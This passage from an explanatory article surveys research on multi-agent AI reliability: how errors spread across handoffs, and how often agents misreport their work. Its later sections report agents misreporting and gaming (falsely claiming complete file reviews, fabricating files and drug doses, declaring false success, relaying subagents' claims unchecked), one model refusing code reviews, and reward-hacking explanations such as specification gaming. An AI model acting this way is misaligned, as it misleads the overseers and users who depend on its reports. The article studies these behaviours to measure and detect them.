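Later fits did show this pattern. According to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026), Hamilton found that curves for leading models flatten out as they would if the failure rate fell during a task. Ord then abandoned the half-life model and concluded that agents' hazard rates "systematically decline as the task goes on". Zhao proves that the curve can't support this conclusion either. If the 80% horizon is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon, METR's type of curve is compatible with a failure rate that falls, stays constant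 or rises during a task.

Human minutes may also be a poor unit for counting an agent's steps. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. A constant failure rate per human minute doesn't fit that range well, because a 30-minute task has fifteen times as many minutes in which to fail as a 2-minute task.

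Under the half-life model, dividing a job among agents doesn't change its chance of success. One 60-minute task is as likely to succeed as all six of the 10-minute tasks it could be divided into, provided that handoffs add no risk of failure and nobody checks the results in between. If longer jobs make individual steps harder, dividing them could help.

### When a longer job makes each step harder

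Zhao tested this with chains of simple arithmetic, in which each step multiplies the previous result by one number and adds another. Each problem had a 48-step version and a 24-step version, which was the first half of the longer one. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, attempted each of 100 problems eight times at each length.

In the first of these experiments, the model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task had 24 steps, but in 573 of 800 when it had 48, a drop of 15.5 percentage points. There was also a drop in every later experiment. With gpt-oss-20b, a model from a different developer, the success rate on the first 48 steps was 31.5 points lower in a 96-step task than in a 48-step task.

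Extrapolating from the failure rate on short tasks was far too optimistic here, because the second half of the long chains went much worse than the first. Squaring the success rate on the short task predicts that 76% of runs would complete all 48 steps, but Zhao's figures imply that at most 22% did.

Longer input seems to cause much of the damage. When Zhao varied the parts of the prompt separately, longer lists of numbers had the largest effect on both models, and asking for more steps added little on Qwen3-8B. If larger models behave the same way, a subagent with a short brief has an advantage over one agent that holds the whole job in its context. But both models are small by current standards, and a fixed list of sums gives an agent no chance to run tests.

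A model's own mistakes can also raise its later error rate, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. They gave models the plan and all the knowledge needed for a long task, so that any failures had to come from carrying it out. Models made more mistakes when their context already contained mistakes from earlier turns. Context length did not fully explain the effect, and larger models were no less prone to it, but letting models reason before answering reduced it.

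Self-conditioning can't affect the chance of a flawless run, because before the first error there are no errors in the context. After that, it makes further errors more likely. If the first mistake permanently raises h from 0.05 to 0.10, the correct share settles at 67% instead of 80%, with repair still at 20%. A new subagent starts without its parent's history, so it should avoid this effect unless the brief carries the mistakes. Experimenters plant errors in handoffs to study whether another agent's errors do the same harm.

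### Why a 50% horizon says little about 99% reliability

In METR's latest assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find that time horizons double about every 3.6 months. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, up from about an hour in March 2025.

For a chain to be reliable, each agent in it must succeed far more than half the time. If failures aren't repaired, 20 tasks in a row will all succeed 99% of the time only if each one succeeds about 99.95% of the time. If the half-life model held, an agent with a 27-hour horizon would reach high success rates only on tasks much shorter than 27 hours.

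| Required success | Share of the 50% horizon | Longest task |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | about 1/3 | 8.7 hours |
| 90% | about 1/7 | 4.1 hours |
| 99% | about 1/70 | 23 minutes |
| 99.9% | about 1/700 | 2.3 minutes |

These figures come from a model that Ord has since abandoned, and other curves give different results. If an agent follows METR's type of curve and its 80% horizon is a quarter of its 50% horizon, its 99% horizon is 1/99 of the 50% horizon, or about 16 minutes. If the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon instead, the 99% horizon drops to about 8 minutes. This small change in the 80% horizon would be hard to detect, but it halves the 99% horizon, which matters more for a chain because each step has to be highly reliable.

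METR doesn't report a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. METR normally runs each task six times, but to show with 95% confidence that an agent fails less than 1% of the time, a tester needs about 300 representative runs without a failure. Showing that it fails less than 0.05% of the time takes about 6,000.

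Even at 50%, the horizon doesn't show whether an agent fails occasionally on every task or always on some tasks, which affects how reliable a chain is. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, METR found that it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. An orchestrator that assigned ten tasks from the reliable third could expect all ten to succeed, while ten tasks that each had a 50% chance of success would all succeed only about once in a thousand attempts.

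The time horizons are also uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) cites METR's estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR has since added harder tasks, but the human completion times used to calculate horizons remain a source of error. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in these times as large as the normal variation between people would raise or lower horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis, so the rate of progress is more certain than the length of the horizons.

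METR's tasks are self-contained, clearly specified and scored by a program, while work inside a company is messier. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares 80% horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with figures that OpenAI and Google have published on their own internal work. The extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also calls METR's own chart misleading, but these ratios are based on extrapolation, not on METR's direct measurements. Ratios this large probably also reflect differences in what counts as a task, not just in performance. Still, a subagent's work is often more like company work than like METR's tasks, because the brief it gets from another agent can be incomplete or distorted.

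### Being right once and being right every time

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures consistency on much simpler tasks. It contains 544 questions that most people can answer in about a minute, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. Each of 18 models answered every question six times, and Kelly and colleagues used these answers to calculate how often a model would get all four variants right four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row.

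The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but on average they would get all 16 answers right in only 85.8% of families. Differences between models also widen. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind when every answer had to be right.

The results also show where the product rule works.

| Measure | GPT-6.2 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
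|---|---|---|
| Right on a single try | 97.8% | 91.2% |
| Same question, 4 tries: predicted from single tries | 91.5% | 69% |
| Same question, 4 tries: measured | 97.5% | 87.8% |
| Whole family, 16 tries: predicted from single tries | 70% | 23% |
| Whole family, 16 tries: predicted from the measured 4-try rate | 90.4% | 59% |
| Whole family, 16 tries: measured | 92.4% | 63.0% |

Multiplying single-try success rates badly underestimates how reliably models answer the same question repeatedly, because a model that gets a question right once usually gets it right again. Multiplication comes close across the four variants of a question. For the top 12 models, the measured result was only 1.9 to 7.8 percentage points above what independent failures would give. Failing one variant only weakly predicted failing the others, and in most families with any failure, models had trouble with only one of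 the four questions.

Agents in a delegation chain do different tasks rather than repeating one. This makes them closer to the case in which multiplying the success rates of each step is nearly accurate, as long as nobody repairs the errors. The percentages don't apply to these chains, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had already failed, tested models without tools, and found that nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading images.

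Averaged across models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong all six times, and half from questions it got right only some of the time. More reasoning improved consistency. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's effort setting from low to high increased the share of families with all 16 answers right from 63.1% to 80.5%, though even at low effort the model almost always got at least one of the 16 right. Retrying or voting could also catch some of the unstable answers, but would not help with questions the model gets wrong every time.

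## What happens to a wrong result when it is handed on

In the repair formula, r is the chance that wrong work becomes correct at the next step. When a different agent performs the next step, r depends on what that agent does with the result it receives.

Suppose the database agent in the six-task release reports that it stores prices in cents, when it stores them in dollars. The server agent needs to know the unit to calculate bills, and it can respond to the report in four ways. It can reject the report and ask for confirmation. It can repair the error by checking the database and correcting the unit to dollars. It can repeat the error by copying it into its notes for the integration agent. Or it can build on the error by dividing every stored price by 100, which would bill the customer 40 cents for a $40 item.

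Building on an error usually does the most damage, because the new errors don't resemble the old one. Correcting the word "cents" in the report doesn't correct the bills. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) studies how errors become harder to detect as successive agents transform them, which affects where checks should go.

Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, similarly distinguish whether an agent rejects, revises or adopts misleading information. They planted errors, measured how much each agent's output changed in response, and combined these measurements to predict the effect on the final answer. The predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the measured effects, compared with 0.47 for a regression that predicted the final effect directly. How individual agents respond to errors therefore explains a good deal of how errors spread, although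 the pattern of connections between agents also matters.

*MASIF* (Huang, Narechania and Sinha, 2026) measures how often errors survive, using a language model to label 3,044 local errors in 1,828 recorded runs. The agent that made the error corrected it in 20% of cases and worked around it in another 14%. An orchestrator or planner stepped in for 10%, and another agent at the same level repaired 1.4%. About 18% went forward unrepaired. Most of the rest were trivial, such as duplicated work or errors with no effect.

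Agents thus dealt with their own errors about three times as often as other agents did, partly because the agent that makes an error gets the first chance to notice it. The figures also leave out any error that decided a run's outcome by itself, so they probably understate how often serious errors survive. Even so, more than half of the successful runs contained at least one local error, so a system that gives the right answer may have come close to giving a wrong one.

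### What the receiving agent has to go on

A receiver can catch a wrong value only if it has something to compare it with, most obviously the document, database or search result the value came from. In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how much this source helps at a single handoff. One agent drafted an answer and a second gave the final one. The second agent saw either the draft or a neutral placeholder, with or without its own evidence. The researchers tested five models as the second agent on five sets of questions.

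Having the source protected receivers less than one might expect. Receivers could answer 2,667 questions correctly from the evidence alone, but once they also saw the draft, they got 297 of these (11%) wrong. In the worst combination of model and test, the figure was 32%. Many of the drafts were right, so the rate for wrong drafts alone must be higher. Gong and colleagues examined 82 of these wrong answers and found that 77 matched the sender's specific wrong answer, so the receivers were copying it despite having the evidence against it.

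Explicitly telling the receiver to put the evidence first did not reduce its copying of errors from the draft. Presenting the draft as unverified tool output instead of a teammate's work, or letting the receiver answer before it saw the draft, also failed to reduce the copying. A general warning helped a little. Telling the receiver exactly where the error was helped most, while pointing to the wrong place didn't help. Removing correct drafts lowered accuracy by 21 to 25 percentage points, so ignoring every draft would not solve the problem.

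Receivers can sometimes recompute a value instead of looking it up, but they need a reason to. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026), the experimenters secretly changed arguments in agents' tool calls, so that a tool could return a valid answer to the wrong question. The share of tasks with wrong outcomes rose from 52% to 75%. Of the 286 tasks that went from right to wrong, 157 did so because the agent never repeated the call with the correct argument. Those agents could have recomputed the value but saw no need to, because the tool appeared to have worked.

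### One wrong number in a chain of sums

A tool that visibly fails is much less dangerous. Chen, Gu and colleagues (2026) show this in *OrchestraBench* with a chain of arithmetic steps, each using the number from the step before. They planted five kinds of fault: a failed tool, an ambiguous instruction, polluted context (false material in what the agent reads), conflicting results from subagents, and acting too early.

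In pipelines of a fixed length, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached the right final answer every time after a tool failure, because it did the calculation itself. It recovered from the ambiguous instruction in 30% of runs by guessing the intended operation. After the other three faults, it never reached the right answer, and every later stage was wrong. Retrying didn't help, because the fault was still in the input.

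These results make sense from the receiver's position. Suppose one stage produces 27 instead of 24, and the next stage has to add 6. Its answer of 33 is correct for the number it received, and nothing about 27 looks wrong.

Chen and colleagues then varied the length of the pipeline from 3 to 7 stages, in 750 runs with one seeded error each. They placed the error at stage 1. This was apparently the second stage, counting from 0, because a three-stage pipeline had only one later stage to corrupt. The table gives the average for the four kinds of fault other than tool failure.

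| Stages | Later stages at risk | Average number corrupted | Share corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.93 | 93% |
| 4 | 2 | 1.85 | 93% |
| 5 | 3 | 2.80 | 93% |
| 6 | 4 | 3.63 | 91% |
| 7 | 5 | 4.67 | 93% |

The number of later stages that went wrong rose from 0.93 to 4.67 because longer pipelines had more stages; the share that went wrong hardly changed. Tool failures did not spread to later stages at any pipeline length.

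Another of their experiments tested whether permission to correct errors is enough without a trusted copy of the earlier value to check against. An agent with both recovered from 67% of the faults that otherwise tended to spread. An agent with only the permission recovered from 8%, about the same as an agent with neither. These figures come from only 24 pairs of runs, but the difference is too large to be due to chance.

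However, the experiment was very different from work in a real company. A single Claude agent played every stage, and the faults came from the prompts instead of arising naturally. All the experiments together cost about $4. Each stage had to use the previous stage's number and had no other source for it, so a chain of sums is close to the worst case for the spread of errors. In the six-task release, by contrast, a wrong price format would spoil the bills but might not affect the login screen. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that much of the growth with chain length follows from how they built the chain.

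The contrast between visible and silent faults probably applies more widely. It held for two other Claude models, and when the same sums were presented as a loan application passing through four roles. In the loan version, though, the agent recovered from only 70% of tool failures. Recovery is also unusually easy in arithmetic because the agent can redo the calculation by hand, whereas an agent whose database query fails can't work out what the database contains.

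### When later agents correct or weaken an error

Agents that rewrite prose do considerably better than agents that pass on numbers. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains in which agents answered questions on ten topics, including photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. Each agent saw the original question and everything the earlier agents had written, then wrote its own version. The study's design includes chains of five and seven agents, but its tables give results only for chains of two and three.

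Jamshidi and colleagues used an automatic score from 0 to 1 to measure how much of each version was false or unsupported. In the three-agent chains, the score fell from 0.42 to 0.27. They also matched individual claims from one version to the next.

| What happened to a claim at a handoff | Share |
|---|---|
| False claim corrected | 35.2% |
| False claim weakened | 19.4% |
| False claim preserved | 21.3% |
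| False claim amplified | 7.3% |
| Claim deleted | 11.4% |
| True claim distorted or wrongly removed | 3.8% |
| Claim changed in some other way | 1.6% |

Agents corrected or weakened more than half of the claims and amplified few. They probably did much better than the agent in the arithmetic chain because they could compare each claim with the original question and their own knowledge of the topic. A model's training data includes a great deal about photosynthesis, but the model has no independent knowledge of a number that exists only in the previous agent's message.

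Some of the improvement came from changing models. In the main chains, the average for each position is identical to the average for one model, which implies that GPT-5.3 always went first, DeepSeek-V3 second and LLaMA-3-70B third. LLaMA also scored best. When Jamshidi and colleagues varied the order, GPT-5.3's score improved from 0.42 when it went first to about 0.33 when it went last. Going later therefore does seem to help, but only a little over half as much as the main result suggests.

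Although the scores fell, factual accuracy also fell slightly over the three-agent chains, from 0.789 to 0.769, as later agents removed or blurred true statements along with false ones. A single agent that could consult retrieved documents was more accurate than the whole chain. Weakening a claim can also make a handoff less useful. If an agent changes "prices are in cents" to "prices are in a standard currency format", the sentence is no longer false, but the server agent still lacks the information it needs to calculate a bill.

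### Repair and harm by role

An agent that changes what it receives can correct a wrong result or spoil a correct one. Barrak (2025), in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, measured both effects in pipelines with three roles. A planner proposed an answer, an executor solved the problem with that answer in view, and a critic reviewed the executor's answer. The questions were multiple-choice, so Barrak could compare the answer at each stage with the right one. A repair turns a wrong answer into a right one, and a harm does the opposite.

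| Model | Role | Repaired | Harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Executor | 1.27% | 0.25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Critic | 2.66% | 0.25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Executor | 10.01% | 0.25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Critic | 3.04% | 1.90% |
| GPT-4o | Executor | 2.28% | 1.33% |
| GPT-4o | Critic | 5.20% | 0.89% |

The repair rates look small because they are shares of all answers, including those that were already right. Barrak describes them as totals over all experiments, but they seem to come from only one of the three tests, AGIEval, because it is the only one where all twelve percentages correspond to whole numbers of questions. The planners' error rates on that test imply that Claude received about 160 wrong answers as executor. It repaired 79 of them, or about half, while Gemini and GPT-4o repaired roughly a tenth of those they received in the same role.

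Claude's high correction rate is probably due in large part to the models it was paired with. As a planner, GPT-4o was wrong on 40% of AGIEval questions, compared with 13% for Claude and 7% for Gemini, and most of the errors that reached Claude came from GPT-4o. A strong agent placed after a weak one has many mistakes to fix and the ability to fix them. Two copies of the same model are less likely to have that advantage.

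One way to invite an agent to doubt is to make it a critic, but the effect varied by model. GPT-4o repaired more answers and harmed fewer as a critic than as an executor. Claude harmed over seven times as many answers when it was the critic as when it was the executor. Harm matters most when most of the incoming work is already correct. If 95 of 100 results arrive correct and the receiver repairs half of the other five, it adds 2.5 correct results on average. Harming about 2.6% of the 95 correct results would cancel that gain.

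The form of the handoff also mattered on some tests. Barrak compared these pipelines with simpler ones that had no defined roles or structured record. On AGIEval, three GPT-4o agents in a row were right 57% of the time in the simple version and 77% in the structured one. On a test of logical reasoning, the same change made no difference. These models are now old, and a multiple-choice letter is unusually simple to hand over, so the distinction between repair and harm will stay useful longer than the rates.

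### Errors in the instructions and errors in the work

Research on these failures began with attempts to classify them. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied more than 1,600 recorded runs of seven systems and produced MAST, a taxonomy of 14 types of failure in three groups: problems with system design and specification (about 44% of failures), misalignment between agents (32%) and poor verification (24%). Developers have since replaced the models those systems used, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so these percentages are a poor guide to current agents.

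Many later experiments, including Chen and colleagues' arithmetic chain, use MAST's failure types, but not all of these types suit delegation. MAST is based on systems whose agents shared a workspace. According to *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), three of its types, including losing the conversation history, don't arise when each agent keeps its own context. That paper's taxonomy adds delegation failures, such as an agent never discovering that another agent has a capability it needs.

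The first MAST group also includes agents that disobeyed good instructions, so it is not a count of bad instructions. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had Claude trace 95 failed runs back to the earliest error behind each failure. In 49 of these runs, an agent showed the MAST symptom of disobeying the task specification. The earliest error was a wrong decision by an agent that had adequate information in 23 of those 49 runs, and a fabrication in 15.

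Of the 95 runs, 4 began with a defective brief and 8 with a fault in coordination, such as a manager agent passing a garbled task to its team. Another 40 began with a wrong decision, 25 with a fabrication and 10 with an observation that an agent misread or dropped. Errors in the work outnumbered errors in the instructions by about six to one. The balance depends heavily on the system. In one design, a fifth of the failures began before the team started work, because the manager had given the team the wrong task, while in another design no failures began that way.

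When the error was in the work, agents often had the information to catch it. In 68 of the 95 runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed. In 60 of those, an agent could see the contradiction but either never mentioned it or noted it and carried on. One verifier observed that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. Even when agents responded to a problem, they never fully removed the error. They typically changed the next action but kept the false assumption behind it.

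Wang and colleagues looked only at failures, so their sample leaves out runs in which agents used the evidence and succeeded. They also didn't have people check Claude's labels, although the starting points Claude chose were within one step of those chosen by human annotators in 59% of the runs where the two could be compared. Their finding still fits the handoff experiments of Gong and colleagues, in which receivers copied wrong answers despite having good evidence.

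An error in the instructions is harder for the receiving agent to deal with than missing information, which the agent can notice. With an error, the agent can do everything right and still produce the wrong result. *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (2026) describes an agent that delegated work on an article without including the article's text. The receiving agent asked for the text, but the sender's process ended without supplying it.

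A false instruction, like the misread tax rule in the specification, leaves no such gap. The server agent could notice the error only if it saw the customer's original request, which in most delegating systems stays with the orchestrator.

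## How often agents report work they did not do

A subagent's report describes both its product and the work behind it. Another agent can check a claim about the product, such as "Prices are in cents", by opening the database, but the parent usually has to trust a claim about the work, such as "I ran all the tests".

Suppose the orchestrator of the six-task release asks the interface agent to open 20 screens in a phone browser and report any faults, and the agent opens 14. If the agent reports "I checked all 20 screens", that is an overclaim, because its own record shows 14. If it lists the faults it found but doesn't mention the six screens it did not open, that is an omission. Every sentence in the report may be true, but the orchestrator will probably assume that the agent opened all 20. If the agent does open all 20 screens, but overlooks a broken button and reports that everything works,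 it has made an honest mistake about the product while accurately reporting the work it did.

To deceive the orchestrator deliberately, the agent would have to know that it had skipped six screens and intend the orchestrator to believe otherwise. Intent is hard to establish in a language model, but testers can count overclaims without establishing it, by comparing the agent's report with the record of its actions.

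### Reviews that skip files

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, built a test called OverclaimBench around this comparison. In each of its five scenarios, the agent's task is to review between 100 and 519 files and write a one-page brief. Three scenarios involve code (a security audit, an infrastructure review and a release check) and two involve text (a set of mathematical proofs and a software team's backlog). The tools worked and the files fitted into each model's context window, so agents could have read every file. The prompt also asked them to explain how they had scoped the review.

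Under a lenient coverage rule, a file counted as touched if the agent or one of its subagents saw at least one line that appeared in no other file. Twelve models each attempted every scenario 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews. Of the remaining 1,140 runs, 774 (67.9%) left at least one file untouched. A language model then sorted the reports on these incomplete reviews, using the list of files each agent had and hadn't touched.

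| What the report on an incomplete review did | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed a complete review | 409 | 52.8% |
| Left the gap unmentioned | 213 | 27.5% |
| Admitted the gap | 152 | 19.6% |

Smyth and colleagues call a report on an incomplete review misleading if it claims the review was complete or doesn't mention the gap. By that definition, 80.4% of the reports on incomplete reviews were misleading, ranging from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Counting only false claims would miss most of Grok-4.6's misleading reports. It falsely claimed a complete review in 8 of its 82 incomplete runs, the lowest rate of any model, but did not mention the gap in another 54.

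The experimenters had planted defects in each collection of files. Agents reported a defect 83% of the time when they had read all the lines needed to identify it, compared with 2% when they had not. Agents that touched every file missed 32% of the defects, while those that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58%. Agents that admitted a gap missed 77%, partly because admissions were most common in the proof review, where defects were hard to spot. Skipping files, rather than the false claim, causes the missed defects, but the claim removes the warning that would have sent someone back to look.

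These rates describe only demanding reviews. Smyth and colleagues designed the scenarios to make thoroughness difficult, with nested folders and evidence scattered over several files, because simpler collections did not reliably produce the behaviour. They refined the scenarios mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model or its developer. There are only five scenarios, so repeating each one 20 times gives a precise figure for a narrow range of work. The lenient rule for what counts as touching a file, however, lowers the rates. Among runs that touched every file, 17.8% had read less than half of the lines.

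### What delegation changes

In the main test, agents chose whether to use subagents. In a second experiment, six Claude and GPT models repeated the five scenarios under two instructions, one requiring them to give substantial parts of the review to subagents and the other forbidding it. This experiment had 1,200 runs in total.

| | Subagents forbidden | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Files touched | 86.9% | 97.3% |
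| Lines read | 67.0% | 87.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete reviews, out of 600 | 342 | 195 |
| Incomplete and misleading | 276 | 183 |
| Incomplete, with the gap admitted | 66 | 12 |

Delegation improved the work. It also cut the number of misleading reports by a third, because fewer reviews were incomplete. But when a delegated review did have a gap, the agent almost never disclosed it. Across the six models, 83% to 100% of incomplete delegated reviews led to misleading reports. (The 83% is for Claude Opus 5 and is based on six reviews.) Most of the drop in disclosure came from the Claude models, whose admissions fell from 56 to 10. The GPT models had made only 10 admissions even without subagents.

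One possible explanation is a selection effect. Agents may have used delegation to finish the reviews whose gaps they would otherwise have admitted, so the reviews that stayed incomplete had small gaps that were easy to overlook. The main test is some evidence against this, because agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it.

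Alternatively, the parent may not know about the gap. The experiment pools what the parent and its subagents read, so if a subagent skips ten files and reports that it read them, a parent that repeats the claim in good faith also counts as misleading. Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic's documentation for Opus 5, where the company acknowledges that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". The experiment treats each team as a single unit, so it can't show how often this happened.

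### When the task fails

*Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied agents that, unlike those in OverclaimBench, could not have finished the work. The study gave 11 models 200 tasks with a built-in obstacle, such as a broken tool or a missing file, and had GPT-5 judge whether the final answer disclosed the problem.

| Obstacle | Behaviour counted | Average rate |
|---|---|---|
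| The tool for reading files is broken | Failure not reported | 62.5% |
| The file doesn't contain the answer | Gap not reported | 76.4% |
| The file is unreadable, but one with a similar name is not | Silent use of the other file | 53.6% |
| There is no tool for downloading the file | Failure not reported | 72.1% |
| The file to download does not exist | Failure not reported | 60.7% |

When the file did not exist, agents wrote a fake one and saved it under the requested name in 45% of cases. That figure excludes agents that hinted anywhere that the content was a placeholder. The logs often show that the agent had the relevant information. In one, a search for a drug's dose returned "Dose found: None", and the agent then gave a specific dose with a plausible explanation. This is stronger evidence than OverclaimBench offers that agents are aware of misreporting, but the paper's definition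 of deception requires only that the report shows more success than the run achieved.

Agents also fail at ordinary tasks that nobody has sabotaged. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) examined 9,876 recorded runs of tau2-bench, which tests agents on requests from simulated customers. The agents failed in 1,730 runs. In 36% of these failures, the agent's last message said it had completed an action, such as a refund, and in 44% it acknowledged that it had not managed the task. The rest were ambiguous. The share of failures ending in such a claim of completion ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which tended to argue in its written reasoning that an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

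The kind of task made an even larger difference. False success accounted for nearly half of the failures in airline and retail tasks but only 3% in telecom tasks, where the simulated customer can also check whether the phone now works. Agents may be less likely to report false success when a second party can check the result, but Advani treats this as a hypothesis because only one domain had such a check and it produced just 15 cases.

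On a second test, AppWorld, agents write "success" or "fail" to a database when they finish. Among 1,879 failed runs where agents made an entry, they wrote "success" in 75.8%. Advani excluded two agent designs that always wrote "success", so this figure covers only designs that sometimes admit failure. The models were also much older and included GPT-4o.

Advani identified false success by comparing the agent's statement with the final state of the system, not with the agent's own record, so false success is not quite the same as overclaiming. An agent that misunderstands a request, cancels the wrong booking and reports that it cancelled the booking would count as a false success, even though it reported its action accurately.

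### Reports from real coding sessions

All of these agents were working on tests. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) studied everyday use instead. They sampled 435 work reports from SWE-chat, a collection of conversations between software developers and their agents, and compared the claims in each report with the record of what the agent had done up to that point. In 162 reports (37.24%), at least one claim was false or went further than the record supported. Of these, 62 contained one such claim, 43 contained two and 57 contained three or more.

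Yang and colleagues' later figures imply that about one claim in five was unfaithful. Reports had roughly six claims each, so if the unfaithful ones were spread at random, well over half of reports would contain at least one. Only 37% did, so the unfaithful claims were concentrated in a minority of reports that had several.

To find out what agents get wrong, Yang and colleagues separately examined 339 claims that agents admitted were incorrect after a user challenged them.

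| Type of unfaithful claim | Share |
|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% |
| Misreported observation, such as a wrong count | 13.3% |
| Unsupported or incorrect technical explanation | 12.4% |
| Real work credited to the wrong file, version or source | 8.3% |

Most of these agents had done real work. In one session, an agent merged two sets of changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had uploaded the result to the wrong copy of the project. Only 13 of the 339 claims misreported whether or when the agent had taken an action, or what that action changed (some claims belong to more than one type). This count may understate how often agents wholly invent work, because the sample depends on users noticing the problem. Users can easily notice that a program still crashes, but a false claim to have read every file leaves no visible trace, so a sample built from complaints will contain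 few such claims.

The 37.24% figure doesn't have this bias, because Yang and colleagues selected those reports without regard to complaints. But the developers were early adopters who had agreed to publish their logs, and "unfaithful" is broader than "overclaimed", since it includes cases where an agent states a guess about the cause of a fault as fact. Yang and colleagues present the figure as a description of their sample, not an estimate for coding agents in general.

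They also built FaithDetector, which gives the model GPT-6 Astra a report, the record that precedes it, and instructions based on their list of error types. They tested it on 2,356 claims against a baseline in which the same model simply looked for unfaithful claims.

| | Baseline | FaithDetector |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims it caught | 59.7% | 87.0% |
| Alarms that were correct | 78.8% | 90.9% |
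| Macro-F1 | 80.4% | 93.1% |

Macro-F1 is the average of two scores, one for faithful claims and one for unfaithful claims, each of which balances missed cases against false alarms. FaithDetector misses about one unfaithful claim in eight. Its macro-F1 score measures agreement with human labels, and Yang and colleagues warn that those labels may contain some of the same errors FaithDetector makes.

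### Progress reports during a task

Orchestrators often need to know how far a subagent has got while it is still working. Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, tested whether agents report their progress accurately on the telecom tasks in tau2-bench. The agent had to end every message to the customer with a tag for the current stage of the task: gathering information, ready to act, partly done or completed. The researchers worked out the correct tag by replaying the conversation and inspecting the state of the system.

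Four of the eleven models that attempted the full set hardly ever included the tag. Among the rest, accuracy depended on the stage. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 were right at least 90% of the time before they acted and nearly 90% once the task was complete, but only 6% to 12% in between. These mid-task errors mostly understated the agent's progress. In the five models that did worst mid-task, 82% to 90% of the wrong tags named a stage before the agent had acted, and 10% to 18% marked the task complete too early.

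Some newer models make the opposite mistake and report finished work as unfinished. Tags from Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 were right 74% to 100% of the time mid-task but only 48% to 64% after completion, when every error was of this kind. Some of this caution is reasonable, because the system may show that the phone works before the customer has confirmed it, and an agent that hands a customer over to a human may not consider the problem solved. GPT-6 Astra also wrapped its tags in extra formatting. Its figures don't penalize this, but a strict program would have rejected all of its tags.

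Reporting finished work as unfinished is safer than the reverse, but it still delays the tasks that depend on that work. In a further trial, Wang and colleagues used a completion marker to determine when a session should end. Sessions stopped because of a missing marker in 22.7% of runs and because of a premature claim in 1.6%.

### Why agents overclaim

The most common explanation is that training rewards the appearance of success. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores a model's attempts at many tasks, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the grader relies on the final report, a model that reviewed only 150 of 240 proofs may score higher by claiming it reviewed them all.

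Smyth and colleagues distinguish two ways training could produce overclaims. In specification gaming, the grader can't tell finished work from a convincing claim, so training rewards the claim whether or not the work was done. In goal misgeneralisation, training tasks are short enough that the model always does the work it reports, so training can't teach it whether the work or the report matters. A model that learned the wrong goal would overclaim only later, on long and tedious tasks. Better graders would address specification gaming, while goal misgeneralisation would call for training tasks in which the agent is likely to fall short. OverclaimBench doesn't test either explanation.

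There is good evidence that confident language can fool automated graders. When Advani asked language models to judge whether agents had completed their tasks, three of them rated runs that ended confidently as 0.27 to 0.36 points more complete, on a scale from 0 to 1, than runs that admitted failure, regardless of the true outcome. A training grader with the same weakness would reward confident endings. OpenAI similarly attributes false claims by its model o3 to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI knows how it trained the model, so its diagnosis carries some weight, although outsiders can't check it.

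Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct experiment, in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, using an early and a late version of o3 from a training run without safety training. They trained one copy of each version further on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing tasks while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and a second copy on documents with those preferences swapped. They then gave each copy a programming task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to be honest.

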